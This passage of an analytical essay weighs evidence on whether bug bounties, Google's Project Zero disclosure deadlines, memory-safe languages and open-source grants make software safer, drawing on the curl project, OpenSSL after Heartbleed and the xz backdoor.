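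Atefi and colleagues conclude that flaws are harder to find in stable releases because testers have already removed many of the easy ones. This is good evidence that searching before release makes some difference to attackers, who must look for the flaws that remain. It is weaker evidence for bounties, since company staff and their automated tools do much of that early searching. People may also rediscover flaws in development versions quickly because everyone is examining the same new code, which would explain part of the difference between development and stable releases.

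Atefi and colleagues found, as Herr and colleagues had, that rediscovery was most likely soon after the first report. They infer that a limited pool of flaws is found quickly, while others may stay hidden for years. Paying for a flaw from that pool may get it reported only a few days sooner, but those days matter if the next person to find it is an attacker.

Outsiders may find flaws that staff miss, because the two groups tend to report different problems. Atefi and colleagues compared their reports in Chromium and Firefox and found statistically significant differences in every property they tested, including severity and the part of the browser affected. In Chromium, staff most often reported memory buffer errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for its data. Outsiders most often reported expired pointers, which lead a program to use memory it has already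 given up. Stable releases, the versions the public uses, accounted for 78.9% of outsiders' Chromium reports and 50.1% of the staff's.

Outsiders therefore complement the staff, at least to some extent, but the staff might still have found the same flaws eventually. A company might also get a similar variety by hiring different people or buying different tools, and Wang and colleagues name this as a major open question about Google's program too. Answering it would take internal records of what staff were about to find, which outsiders do not have.

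Comparing the flaws outsiders report with those attackers exploit matters most for assessing harm, but this comparison has the least data. Atefi and colleagues could identify only 37 Chromium flaws and 18 Firefox flaws that attackers had exploited in the wild. All 37 Chromium flaws affected stable releases, and 71.4% had high severity, compared with 45.3% of outsiders' reports. In Firefox, 62.5% of the exploited flaws were critical, compared with 25.8% of outsiders' reports. Attackers most often exploited memory buffer errors, which outsiders also reported frequently. But outsiders relatively rarely reported flaws in XPConnect, the Firefox component with the most exploited flaws.

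Some of these differences are unsurprising. Attackers have no reason to attack a test version that hardly anyone uses, and engineers may rate a flaw as more severe once they know about an attack. Atefi and colleagues warn that the number of exploited flaws may be too small to support general conclusions. Even so, their advice to pay more for the kinds of flaw that attackers use seems sensible, and Google's experience suggests that researchers would respond.

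Only about one in 700 of the Chromium reports concerned a flaw that attackers were known to have used. The other fixes may still have prevented attacks. The records would show no exploitation if the bounty helped the company fix every flaw before an attacker could use it, but also if no attacker had ever been interested.

### Three economic objections

A bounty may change how a company behaves before it releases software. Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang's *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024) models a software vendor, friendly hackers and malicious hackers, each acting in its own interest. In the model, a vendor with a bounty makes more profit and releases its software earlier, with more flaws, because it can rely on friendly hackers to find some of them afterward. Customers get the software sooner but carry more of the risk.

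If vendors behave this way, the number of flaws that a bounty uncovers overstates its benefit, since some of those flaws would never have reached the public without it. The browser data suggest that these flaws could also go unpatched for longer. A flaw in a Chromium development release took 12 days to patch on average, while one in a stable release took 81. But Atefi and colleagues found signs that testers were removing many easy flaws before release, so Google and Mozilla had evidently not left all the testing to bounty hunters. Earlier release would be profitable under the model's assumptions, but finding out how often it happens would require comparing vendors' release schedules and testing budgets before and after they adopted bounties.

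Inviting more people can also leave a company worse off. In the same model, the best number of friendly hackers increases with the expected number of malicious ones but stays below it. To see why there is a limit, suppose each hunter has a 30% chance of finding a flaw, independently of the others, and fixing it is worth $20,000 to the company after paying the bounty. The first hunter is worth an expected $6,000. With nine hunters already searching, the chance that somebody finds the flaw is 96%, and a tenth raises it to 97.2%, which is worth about $240. If the tenth hunter also sends three false reports that cost $100 each to check, the company loses money on that hunter.

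Crowding also hurts bug hunters, because a duplicate report usually earns nothing. As more people search, each hunter is less likely to be first and has less reason to search hard. This may be why paying the best researchers more can work better than attracting more researchers.

A company could also spend the money on tools that find flaws. Moussouris and colleagues simulated the market for zero-days in *The Wolves of Vuln Street* (2015) and concluded that paying for such tools would shrink attackers' stockpiles more efficiently than raising the price of each flaw. The conclusion is notable because Moussouris then worked at HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programs. A bounty payment removes one flaw, while a good tool can find many of the same kind and be run again on every new version. However, attackers can often use the tool as well.

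The history of curl, a free program for transferring data that runs in phones, cars and servers, allows a rough comparison between bounties and AI tools. From April 2019 to January 2026, its bounty produced 87 confirmed flaws, or about one a month, for a little over $100,000 in rewards. Stenberg (2026), who founded curl and still leads its development, has documented what happened next in *High-Quality Chaos* and other posts. In May 2026, he estimated that scans with AI tools, mainly from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI, had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months. Probably a dozen or more of these bugs were vulnerabilities serious enough for the CVE catalogue. That is about the same pace as the bounty, with many ordinary bugs fixed as well. We cannot say which was better value for money without knowing what the scans cost, but the argument for tools looks stronger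 than it did in 2015.

### When AI writes the reports

The models behind these tools can also write long, confident reports about flaws that do not exist, and people who submit them to bounty programs risk almost nothing. Before 2025, somewhat more than 15% of the reports to curl described real vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg. In 2025 the share fell below 5%. If checking a report takes two hours, the checking time per real vulnerability rose from about 13 hours to more than 40.

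Stenberg tried to screen out the bad reports. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, recounted that a form asking people to declare their use of AI worked for three or four reports, after which people stopped admitting it. People Stenberg banned could open new accounts. Public shaming helped a little. The curl project ended all payments on January 31, 2026, hoping to remove the incentive to report invented flaws.

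At first the flood of reports stopped, though curl had also moved its reporting to another platform, which may have confused people. After curl returned to HackerOne in March without offering rewards, reports came in at twice the 2025 rate. Most were now good, and the share that turned out to be real vulnerabilities was back at 15–16%. Stenberg judged that nearly all of the reporters had used AI. With twice as many reports and at least three times the success rate, curl was receiving real flaws at least six times as fast as in 2025, while paying nothing for them.

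This is hard to reconcile with the idea that researchers search mainly for the reward. It fits the low elasticities better, since many people evidently want the credit, the practice or a safer curl. But the models were improving at the same time, so curl's experience doesn't isolate the effect of ending a bounty. Curl was also atypical in 2025. According to HackerOne's figures, reports to comparable projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, stayed flat or declined slightly while curl's rose sharply.

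Elsewhere, bad reports remained a problem into the spring. Submissions to Bugcrowd, a competitor of HackerOne, more than quadrupled over three weeks in March 2026, and most were false or of low quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. The software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April for the same reason. So within a few weeks, some projects were overwhelmed by false reports and others by true ones. Better screening can help with false reports, but people still have to fix the bugs that true reports identify.

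GitHub, which hosts the code of many open-source projects, chose to screen researchers. Under rules for reports made from July 27, GitHub (2026) pays members of the public $250 for a minor flaw and $10,000 for a critical one. An invitation-only program for researchers with a proven record pays $1,000 for a minor flaw and at least $30,000 for a critical one. One critical finding or seven minor ones are enough to qualify. Newcomers without a reputation on HackerOne get up to four attempts to establish one. Concentrating money on the best researchers is consistent with what Google learned in 2024, but the lower public rewards could discourage talented newcomers from starting.

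A shortage of people to fix flaws affected the Internet Bug Bounty, which software companies had funded since 2012 to reward people who found flaws in shared open-source code, including curl's. The program stopped taking new submissions in spring 2026. HackerOne, which ran it, said AI-assisted research had upset the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. The Node.js project, which maintains widely used software for running web applications, relied on the program to fund its own rewards. Its volunteers had no budget to replace that money but still accepted reports, according to Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*.

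For curl, more good reports did not reduce harm proportionally. Almost all of the flaws had low or medium severity. Stenberg complained that AI models were trying combinations of settings that no real user would choose, and that fixing the resulting flaws protected nobody. Each CVE entry still creates work for security teams around the world, who must decide whether to update. One exception, found by Anthropic's OSS Scanner, was among the 22 vulnerabilities that curl fixed in its October 2026 release. In rare conditions, it could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine.

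The maintainers were meanwhile overwhelmed, so in July 2026 they refused all vulnerability reports except those from customers with support contracts. They used the month to take vacation and work on neglected parts of the code. Stenberg (2026) called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. No emergency came up during it, but Stenberg said it was too early to know whether attackers had benefited.

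A later measure has a more definite drawback. Since October 26, curl has asked people to report flaws of low and medium severity in public, so that more volunteers can help assess and fix them. Attackers can now read about these flaws before the fix is released, sometimes weeks earlier. Stenberg accepts that this gives them slightly more time to exploit the flaws and sees no way to avoid it. In Rescorla's terms, the volume of reports has increased the harm from publication, even though most of the reports are correct.

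Paying people more to find flaws would not help get those flaws fixed. The Internet Bug Bounty awarded just over $1.5 million in the 14 years from 2012. People who found flaws received 80% of it, and the remaining 20%, roughly $300,000, supported fixing them.

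## Do in-house security research teams make attacks harder?

Project Zero, Google's best-known team for finding security flaws, gets companies to fix flaws by threatening to publish them. Google set it up in 2014 to examine widely used products, most of them made by other companies. The researchers report a flaw to the vendor, wait a fixed time and then publish the details, whether or not a patch exists. Tim Willis, the team's manager, said in 2020 that it wanted to "make attacks using zero-day exploits more costly", according to ITPro's *Google’s Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures*. The team could get many flaws fixed and still not achieve this if attackers had plenty of others to use.

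### The deadline and how it changed

Project Zero (2019) says that for more than a decade before the team existed, its researchers let vendors decide when to publish details of a flaw. Many fixes took over six months and some never came. A vendor that believes nobody else knows about a flaw has little reason to hurry. Google (2015) argued that this belief was often wrong because attackers invest considerably more in finding flaws than defenders do, but it gave no figure. Project Zero says it can't know for sure when an attacker already has a flaw it reports.

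Project Zero has always given vendors 90 days to fix a flaw, but it has repeatedly changed its rules on when it publishes. In early 2015, after publishing unpatched flaws in Apple and Microsoft products, it added a 14-day grace period for vendors that had already scheduled a patch (MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy*, 2015). From 2020 it waited the full 90 days even when a patch came early. A year later it switched to publishing 30 days after a patch that met the deadline, to give users time to install it (ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws*).

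Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* on November 13 that the team was dropping both the grace period and the 30 days, and shortening the deadline. The effect of each rule is clearest for a vendor that releases its patch on day 40.

| Rule in force from | Details published if the patch comes on day 40 | Details published if no patch comes |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | about day 40 | day 90 |
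| 2020 | day 90 | day 90 |
| 2021 | day 70 | day 90 |
| November 2026 | day 90 | day 90 |
| February 2027 | day 60 | day 60 |
| January 2028 | day 30 | day 30 |

Under the 2028 rule, anyone could read about this flaw ten days before users could install the fix. Silvanovich defends the rule on the grounds that AI models have made secrecy less useful. Attackers are more likely to find the same flaw themselves, and they can work out an exploit from a patch so quickly that withholding the details afterward protects hardly anyone. A second reason is that the team no longer has time to argue with vendors over whether each flaw counts as fixed, because it now finds several a week in products where it used to find a few a year.

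The deadline is seven days for flaws that attackers are already using. The team can make exceptions when publication would cause harm on a huge scale, but it has done so only five times in 12 years, according to Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*.

Since July 2025, within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team has named the vendor, the product and the date the deadline expires. Willis (2025) explained that many fixes get stuck between companies. A chip maker may repair its driver, for example, but the phone makers that use it may not have included the new version yet. With early notice, they know to expect a patch. The company that sells the hospital's scan viewer would have known in March that something was wrong with the image library. Big Sleep, Google's AI-run search for flaws, adopted the same practice.

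It is hard to tell whether the notices have made phone makers deliver fixes faster. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, the public list of notices, has a column for the date a fix first reached a user's device. The entry was "Unknown" for 46 of the 57 reports from 2026 that vendors had closed by November 3.

### Did the deadline speed up repairs?

By July 2025, vendors had missed the patch deadline for 95 of 2,131 flaws, which gives Project Zero a success rate of 95.5%. That total excludes flaws that vendors declined to fix, and since February 2015 Project Zero has counted fixes made during the grace period as on time. Of the 1,927 flaws since then, vendors fixed 1,629 (84.5%) within 90 days and another 238 during the grace period. They missed the extended deadline for the remaining 60.

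Subtracting these figures from the totals leaves 204 flaws from the team's first months. Vendors missed the deadline for 35 of them, so they fixed about 83% within 90 days. Vendors were therefore nearly as punctual at the beginning as in the following decade, and most of the later improvement in the official rate came from the extra 14 days. The deadline may still have made vendors faster as soon as Google introduced it, and the researchers' memory of six-month waits suggests that it did.

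Schoen (2022) published average repair times by vendor for the reports made from 2019 to 2021. The number of reports is in parentheses.

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | Fixed within 90 days, all three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 71 days (61) | 63 days (13) | 64 days (11) | 87% |
| Microsoft | 85 days (46) | 87 days (18) | 76 days (16) | 76% |
| Google | 49 days (26) | 22 days (13) | 53 days (17) | 95% |
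| Linux | 32 days (12) | 22 days (8) | 15 days (5) | 96% |
| Others | 63 days (54) | 54 days (35) | 29 days (14) | 82% |
| All | 67 days (199) | 54 days (87) | 52 days (63) | 85% |

The overall average fell by 15 days in two years. Changes in the mix of reports the team sent explain almost none of the fall. With 2019's mix, the 2021 average would still have been 53 days. However, about two-thirds of the improvement comes from the "others", which had only 14 reports in 2021, and Schoen warns that the team may have been examining different companies' products by then. Microsoft and Apple, which received the most reports, improved by 9 and 7 days.

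There has been little sign of further progress since. By November 3, 2026, the 90-day deadline had passed for 46 of that year's reports. Vendors had closed 37 of them (80%) on time and three up to 11 days late, while six were still open. The 40 closed reports had taken about 50 days on average. Microsoft even seems to have slowed down for a while. It took an average of 90 days to fix the 12 Windows flaws listed in Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025*. Seven took more than 90 days, though Microsoft fixed them all within the grace period. Microsoft appears to have been working to the deadline, although Schoen suspected that its monthly patch schedule partly caused its earlier delays.

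As evidence that the deadline changed vendors' behavior, Project Zero cites one vendor that responded 40% faster over seven years and another that doubled the frequency of its security updates. It names neither company and offers no comparison with flaws reported without a deadline. Schoen acknowledges that vendors may treat Project Zero's reports as special because they know publication will follow. If so, the deadline works, but the repair times are a poor guide to how quickly vendors fix flaws reported by others.

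They could even mask delays in fixing flaws reported by other people. Vendors told Silvanovich that a very tight deadline would make them fix the team's reported flaws before more dangerous ones reported by others, and Project Zero has acknowledged that some vendors already give its reports priority over other people's. Measuring the net effect would require comparing repair times for all the serious flaws reported to a vendor, with and without deadlines. Schoen asked vendors to publish their repair times for purposes like this.

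For open-source browsers, Schoen also separated the time spent writing a patch from the time spent releasing it. Chrome's developers published a patch in the project's code after 5 days on average but took another 25 to ship it to users. For WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser, the figures were 12 and 61 days. During those two months, an attacker who followed the code could read the fix before any Safari user could install it. Writing patches faster would have made little difference there, so a deadline for releasing the patch would help more than a deadline for writing it.

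### Are attackers using fewer zero-days?

If Project Zero has made attacks much more expensive, there might be fewer of them. Google's threat intelligence group counted 100 zero-days exploited in the wild in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) describes the annual count as stable within a range of 60 to 100, which is higher than before 2021.

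These counts include only attacks that somebody noticed, so a rise can reflect more attacks, better detection or both. When the number jumped in 2021, Maddie Stone of Project Zero attributed most of the increase to better detection and to vendors' greater willingness to admit that attackers had exploited a flaw (*The More You Know, The More You Know You Don't Know*, 2022). The totals also change later as investigators discover old attacks. Google first counted 97 zero-days for 2023 and now counts 100.

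The number of zero-days can rise because attacking has become harder. Modern phones have several layers of protection, and an attacker may need a separate flaw for each. Charrier and colleagues say that several attacks on phones discovered in 2025 used three or more flaws, which helped to raise the number of mobile zero-days from 9 to 15. For example, ten attacks with one flaw each would add 10 to the total, while six attacks with three flaws each would add 18.

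Counts also depend on definitions. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. For 23.4% of them, or about 116, the evidence of exploitation dated from the day of publication or earlier. That is more than Google found in all of 2025. The share was down from 28.9% in 2025, which could mean that defenders were finding more flaws before attackers did, or that attackers were exploiting more flaws after publication. VulnCheck found that the median time from publication to known exploitation had fallen from 120 days to 80.

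Changes in what attackers target are more revealing. Browsers made up less than 10% of the zero-days in 2025, a record low, after dominating the list in 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues take this as a sign that browser makers' defenses are working, but warn that attackers have also become better at hiding. Chrome's sandbox keeps a malicious web page away from the rest of the machine. The escapes found in 2025 went through the operating system or the graphics chip's software, and none relied on a general weakness in the sandbox itself.

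Meanwhile, business products accounted for a record 43 zero-days, or 48% of the total. Of these, 21 were in security and networking products such as firewalls, which attackers can reach from the internet and which usually can't run the software that detects intrusions. Many of these products had simple flaws that let an attacker insert commands through an input field. Attacking one may well take less work than attacking Chrome ever did.

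There is fairly good evidence that breaking into a browser has become harder, but less evidence that attackers as a whole are worse off. A government that wants to read one dissident's messages can't attack a firewall instead of the dissident's phone, so the extra difficulty matters. A spy or criminal who wants to get into a company has more targets to choose from. Even the government can share the extra cost by buying from commercial surveillance companies, which can spread the cost of an exploit over many customers. In 2025, for the first time, Google attributed more zero-days to these companies than to traditional state espionage groups.

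### What exploits cost

Exploit prices seem to measure attackers' costs more directly. In 2024, Crowdfense, an exploit broker that sells mainly to governments, offered $5–7 million for an iPhone exploit, up to $5 million for Android, up to $3.5 million for Safari and up to $3 million for Chrome, according to 9to5Mac. All were higher than in 2019. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) explains that the highest prices are for complete, reliable attacks that need no action from the victim and are hard to detect. It cites people in the business who attribute the increases to exploitation becoming more complex and taking longer.

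But prices also depend on demand. When a Russian company offered $20 million for a set of phone exploits, 9to5Mac's *iOS and Android security is driving up the price* named both better security and the war in Ukraine as reasons for rising prices. Experts quoted in Dark Reading's *Bug Bounty Awards Climb as Software Security Improves* disagreed over whether government demand or a shortage of usable exploits mattered more. The prices on brokers' lists are also only offers, and outsiders rarely learn what brokers pay.

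Comparing exploit prices across products is a better guide, since a general rise in demand should affect all of them. In 2019 the broker Zerodium offered more for Android exploits than for iPhone exploits for the first time. CERT-EU's *Android exploits commanding higher price than ever before* (2019) suggested that Android's security might have overtaken Apple's. iPhone exploits have also become cheaper at times, which an analyst quoted by SecurityWeek attributed to a larger supply. Both cases suggest that exploits cost more when they are harder to find. They don't isolate the effect of Project Zero's work, because phone makers were adding new protections during the same years.

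Intensive searching for flaws could also lower the price of exploits while making each month of access more expensive. *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026) argues that an exploit for software that AI models constantly examine is worth less from the start, because somebody else will probably find the flaw soon. A $3 million exploit costs $50,000 a month if it works for five years, but $500,000 a month if it works for six months. A buyer who expects the shorter life will offer less than $3 million, so the price may fall even as the monthly cost rises. d'Antoine, who runs an offensive research company, gives no measurements of how long exploits last. Still, it is interesting that someone on the attackers' side of the market complains about too much searching.

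### Removing whole kinds of flaw

Finding flaws one at a time doesn't stop programmers from making the same mistakes again. *Zero Day Attacks* (2026) analyzed all 380 zero-days that Project Zero recorded in real attacks from 2014 to 2025 and traced almost 71% to one kind of mistake, memory corruption, which also caused the flaw in the image library.

In 2016 Google launched OSS-Fuzz, which tests open-source programs by feeding them huge numbers of malformed inputs and recording which ones cause a crash, a method called fuzzing. Google provides the computers for free and reruns the tests whenever the code changes. By May 2025, according to the project's own page, OSS-Fuzz had helped find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in 1,000 projects. That is about six times as many vulnerabilities as Project Zero had reported, though Project Zero picks flaws it considers serious.

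The timing of these discoveries is more impressive than their number. Zhu and Böhme, in *Regression Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), found that recent code changes had introduced 77% of 23,000 bugs reported by OSS-Fuzz. If developers catch such a bug before releasing the new version, users never need to install a patch, and publishing the bug gives attackers nothing to use. The number of attacks this prevented is unknown. Ding and Le Goues, in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (2021), found that developers often fixed the bugs quickly but rarely requested CVE entries for them, so researchers can't easily compare these bugs with the flaws attackers use.

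Fuzzing also misses flaws that only a very particular input can trigger. In September 2023, Google patched libwebp, its library for opening images, because attackers were exploiting a flaw in it. OSS-Fuzz had been testing libwebp for years. Ben Hawkes, a former head of Project Zero, explained in *The WebP 0day* (2023) that a fuzzer was very unlikely to create an image that would trigger the flaw.

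Android's developers tried to avoid introducing memory errors by writing more and more of their new code, from about 2019, in languages such as Rust, Java and Kotlin, which prevent most of these errors automatically. Vander Stoep's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022) reports that memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 35% in 2022. Vander Stoep later reported in *Rust in Android* (2025) that the share was 24% in 2024 and fell below 20% for the first time in 2025.

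The share fell fast even though most of the old code was still there. Vander Stoep and Rebert explain in *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) that most flaws are in new code, because people gradually find and fix those in old code. They estimate that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code.

As an invented example, suppose programmers add 100 memory flaws a year, and people find and fix a quarter of the existing ones each year. The total settles at 400, where the 100 flaws fixed each year equal the 100 added. If all new code is then memory-safe, the total falls to 300 after one year, 225 after two and about 95 after five, a 76% drop without anyone rewriting old code. A company that kept adding 100 flaws a year would have to find and fix them much faster to achieve the same result.

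Memory-safety flaws' share of Android vulnerabilities fell partly because other kinds of flaw became more common. Vander Stoep reported 223 memory-safety flaws in 2019 and 85 in 2022. Dividing each count by its share of that year's vulnerabilities gives totals of roughly 290 and 240. So memory-safety flaws fell by 62%, but the total fell by only about 17%, because other flaws increased from around 70 to around 160. People looking for flaws may have switched to other kinds once memory errors became scarce. Android users still benefited, since memory errors tend to be among the most dangerous flaws, but by less than the falling share suggests.

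Android also changed in other ways during those years, and no version of it stayed with the old languages for comparison. The best evidence that the languages made the difference comes from comparing code within Android. Vander Stoep found about 1,000 memory-safety flaws per million lines of C and C++, the older languages, and about 0.2 per million lines of Rust. That is a 5,000-fold difference, which Google rounds down to a thousandfold. The two bodies of code do different jobs, and people have had longer to search the older one for flaws, but neither fact could plausibly explain a difference close to 5,000-fold.

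The change has affected attackers more slowly. There were 17 mobile zero-days in 2023 and 15 in 2025, counting both iPhones and Android. Some of the Android attacks exploited software for Qualcomm and Mali graphics chips, which Google doesn't write. Lbath and colleagues found a surge in reports of decade-old flaws, which suggests that AI could also weaken the assumption that code becomes safer with age. If cheap models can find flaws that human researchers missed, Google may have to rewrite or thoroughly search its old code after all.

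### Exposed users and the choice of targets

Vendors have complained since 2015 that disclosure deadlines punish customers for the vendor's slowness. Project Zero replied that publishing an unpatched flaw made little difference to attackers in the short term. It said a report usually describes only one of the flaws needed for a complete attack, and anyone skilled enough to supply the rest could probably have attacked without the report. It added that fixes tended to arrive soon after a missed deadline, and that all users got faster patches in exchange for this small risk.

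That argument was reasonable when an expert needed weeks to turn a report into an exploit. Silvanovich now says that AI models have made exploitation much faster, which undermines it. The remaining argument is that attackers will find the flaw anyway, and AI has strengthened it. In Rescorla's terms, both the chance of rediscovery and the harm from publication have risen, and nobody has measured which has risen more. Silvanovich concedes that secrecy still has some short-term benefit, and gives this as a reason to shorten the deadline in stages.

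Slow patching will soon carry more risk. At the speed vendors handled the 46 reports from 2026 whose 90 days had run out, a strict 90-day deadline would have exposed nine unpatched flaws, a 60-day deadline 25, and a 30-day deadline 31. Project Zero is counting on vendors to speed up. They may, if they have been timing their fixes to the deadline. But some vendors warned Silvanovich that companies facing an impossible deadline might stop trying to meet it.

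The early notices raise a milder version of the same concern, since attackers can learn from them where to look. Willis answered in 2025 that the notices contain no technical details and that everyone knows complex software has flaws. That is a good answer for a notice that mentions Windows, which is useless to an attacker, but one that mentions FreeType, a small library for displaying fonts, narrows the search much more. Simecek and colleagues found that cheap models could recognize many flaws when told which files to examine, so Willis's answer is probably less true for small projects than it was a year ago.

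The team's record is evidence against another objection, that Google pays people to embarrass its competitors. Of the 376 flaws that the team reported from 2019 to 2021, 96 were in Microsoft's products, 85 in Apple's and 60 in Google's. Schoen says that individual researchers largely choose their own targets. The team also says that it treats Google like any other vendor, with the same deadline, and doesn't give Google's engineers early access to flaws in other companies' software. Its published record for 2026 supports this. On November 3, five of the six overdue flaws were in Android or Google's Pixel phones, and the oldest two had been waiting for 231 days.

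Equal treatment after a flaw is found doesn't show that the team searches in the right places. Of its 107 reports in 2026 up to that date, 44 concerned Apple products, and most of the rest concerned other phone software, image and video libraries, and operating systems. These are sensible places to look for flaws that spyware companies use against phones. None of the reports concerned a firewall or other security appliance, although Google's own threat analysts had found more than a fifth of 2025's zero-days in security and networking products.

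## Do grants make shared software safer?

On April 7, 2014, the public learned of Heartbleed, a flaw in the free encryption library OpenSSL that let attackers steal private keys and passwords from web servers. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) cites an estimate that Heartbleed exposed 24–55% of popular encrypted websites. The OpenSSL project had no full-time developers, received about $2,000 a year in donations and had nearly 1,500 open issues.

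Steve Marquess, who handled OpenSSL's commercial contracts, told Threatpost that most of the companies relying on the software had "no clue they even used it". Companies that do know may still leave others to pay for its upkeep, as is usual with public goods. Suppose better upkeep would cost $500,000 a year and save each of 1,000 companies $2,000 a year. Together they would save $2 million, but any company that paid the whole bill would lose $498,000.

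### What the Heartbleed money bought

Within weeks, the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, created the Core Infrastructure Initiative to pool companies' money. Nineteen companies initially committed almost $4 million, according to OpenForum Europe's *More than a year after Heartbleed, has anything changed*. The first recipients were OpenSSL, the remote-login program OpenSSH and the Network Time Protocol, which keeps computers' clocks in step. The initiative did not disclose how much each project received (eWeek's *Linux Foundation's CII Funds Efforts to Prevent the Next Heartbleed*), so outsiders can't calculate what each dollar achieved. By 2015, eWeek put the commitments at roughly $5.5 million over three years.

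The initiative paid two full-time OpenSSL developers for three years and commissioned a security audit of the project, according to OpenSSL (2023). Other donations paid for two more developers. By December 2014, the team had grown from two main developers to 15 members. The team deleted old code, including support for insecure protocols, began requiring a core member to review every change, and eventually more than tripled the number of automated tests. Walden divided the project's reported flaws into three periods.

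| | Before Heartbleed | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported | 64 | 91 | 22 |
| Flaws per year | 4.0 | 30.3 | 7.3 |
| Average severity (out of 10) | 5.6 | 5.3 | 4.2 |

Only five of the 91 flaws reported in 2014–2016 were in code written after Heartbleed. Reports had jumped because people were finally looking, and Walden concludes that a low count may just mean that nobody is searching. The fall in severity is better evidence that users became safer than the later decline in reports, since OpenSSL had also averaged seven reported flaws a year in the four years before Heartbleed.

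It is harder to say how much of this the grant achieved. Walden studied one project and had no similar project without a grant for comparison. Heartbleed itself also drew a lot of attention to OpenSSL. The number of people who had contributed code rose from 51 before Heartbleed to 554 after it, although 331 of the newcomers contributed only once. Only one vulnerability report credits the team that did the initiative's audit. Sixteen reports name the method used to find the vulnerability, and in all 16 it was fuzzing. Nine of those credit OSS-Fuzz, which Google pays for separately. The salaries probably did more good than the audit, because someone had to review and fix what the newcomers and tools found.

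Many old flaws in OpenSSL survived its audits. A second audit, published in 2019, concentrated on new features, and a grant paid for another in 2023. Yet in January 2026 OpenSSL fixed 12 flaws that AISLE's AI system had found, some of which dated from 1998 (Infosecurity Magazine's *Autonomous System Uncovers Long-Standing OpenSSL Flaws*). One of them, described in Mraz's *OpenSSL Security Advisory* (2026), was a missing check that could let a doctored file overrun memory, much like the flaw in the image library. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.5* lists low-severity flaws published in November 2026 that affected versions going back to 2015. The audits may still have removed flaws that attackers would have found sooner. But an audit examines part of the code for a few weeks, using the methods available at the time, and programmers keep changing the code afterward.

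OpenSSL saw the grant as a stopgap and looked for steadier income. Since 2020 it has earned most of its money from support contracts. In 2023 it had just over 70 of them, which paid for eight full-time staff. Customers get technical help, fixes for versions the project no longer supports, or a certificate that many need to sell to governments. Companies that would not pay for the shared code will pay for services that only customers receive, and the income also supports the shared code. This works for a library that thousands of companies need to certify, but a small image library has much less to sell.

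### Grants for staff, audits and tools

The Linux Foundation's later work is done through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) and its grant-making project, Alpha-Omega. Google and Microsoft started Alpha-Omega in February 2022 with $5 million, and Amazon Web Services joined later. Its first grants supported Node.js, the Eclipse Foundation and the foundations behind the Python and Rust programming languages. In 2023 Alpha-Omega made ten grants to eight organizations, according to its *Reports*.

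Even the size of the 2024 grants is uncertain. OpenSSF reports nearly $6 million, while Alpha-Omega reports nearly $4.5 million for what appears to be the same list of work. One figure might count money promised and the other money paid. The list includes security staff at ten organizations, improvements to the Linux kernel and audits of widely used software.

Alpha-Omega's *Quarterly Report Q3 2025* (2025) describes a new release system that six Apache projects were testing, training sessions at Eclipse, and FreeBSD's move to a newer version of OpenSSL. These are outputs, meaning things the money paid for directly. The outcome that matters to users is fewer serious flaws, or flaws that stay open for less time. The report also mentions that Node.js fixed critical vulnerabilities, which is closer to an outcome. But Node.js would presumably have fixed them without a grant, perhaps more slowly,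 so the grant's effect is any difference in speed.

Amazon's Mark Ryland said the work had "proven it can deliver real results", citing fixes in Node.js and in Python's package index (ITOps Times), but Amazon is one of the funders, so his judgment is not independent. Walden's study covers only one project, but it is more useful because an outsider did it and it follows flaws over several years. Repeating it for Alpha-Omega's recipients and for similar projects without grants would show much more about whether grants make software safer than another list of grants would.

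### The xz backdoor

In 2024 a contributor using the name Jia Tan tried to add a backdoor, or hidden way in for attackers, to XZ Utils, a compression tool included in many versions of Linux. Nextgov's *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity* (2025) says the case challenged a long-standing assumption that all contributors mean well. Jia Tan had spent about two years doing useful work for the project's overstretched volunteer maintainer and gained the authority to publish new versions. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor that March after noticing that remote logins on a test machine had slowed slightly.

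An audit of XZ Utils in 2023 would probably have missed this attack, because the backdoor didn't exist yet. An audit in March 2024 might have missed it too, since part of the malicious code was in the packaged release but not in the public source code that auditors normally read. Alpha-Omega's grants for release tools address this problem more directly. A system that builds every release automatically from the public code would have removed that hiding place, though Jia Tan could have looked for another.

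Paying for a second maintainer might have helped more, because Jia Tan exploited one maintainer's exhaustion. But a funder would still have had to judge which volunteers to trust, and in 2023 could easily have picked Jia Tan, who was by then one of the project's most active contributors.

### DARPA's competition for automatic repair

Grants usually pay people to find and fix flaws. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried to make both jobs cheaper. Its AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, offered prizes from a $30.5 million pool for systems that find flaws and write patches without human help. Forty-two teams entered, and seven reached the final in August 2025.

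The organizers planted 63 flaws in copies of real open-source projects. Together, the teams' systems found 54 of them (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA originally said there were 70 planted flaws, which put the same results at 77% and 61%.

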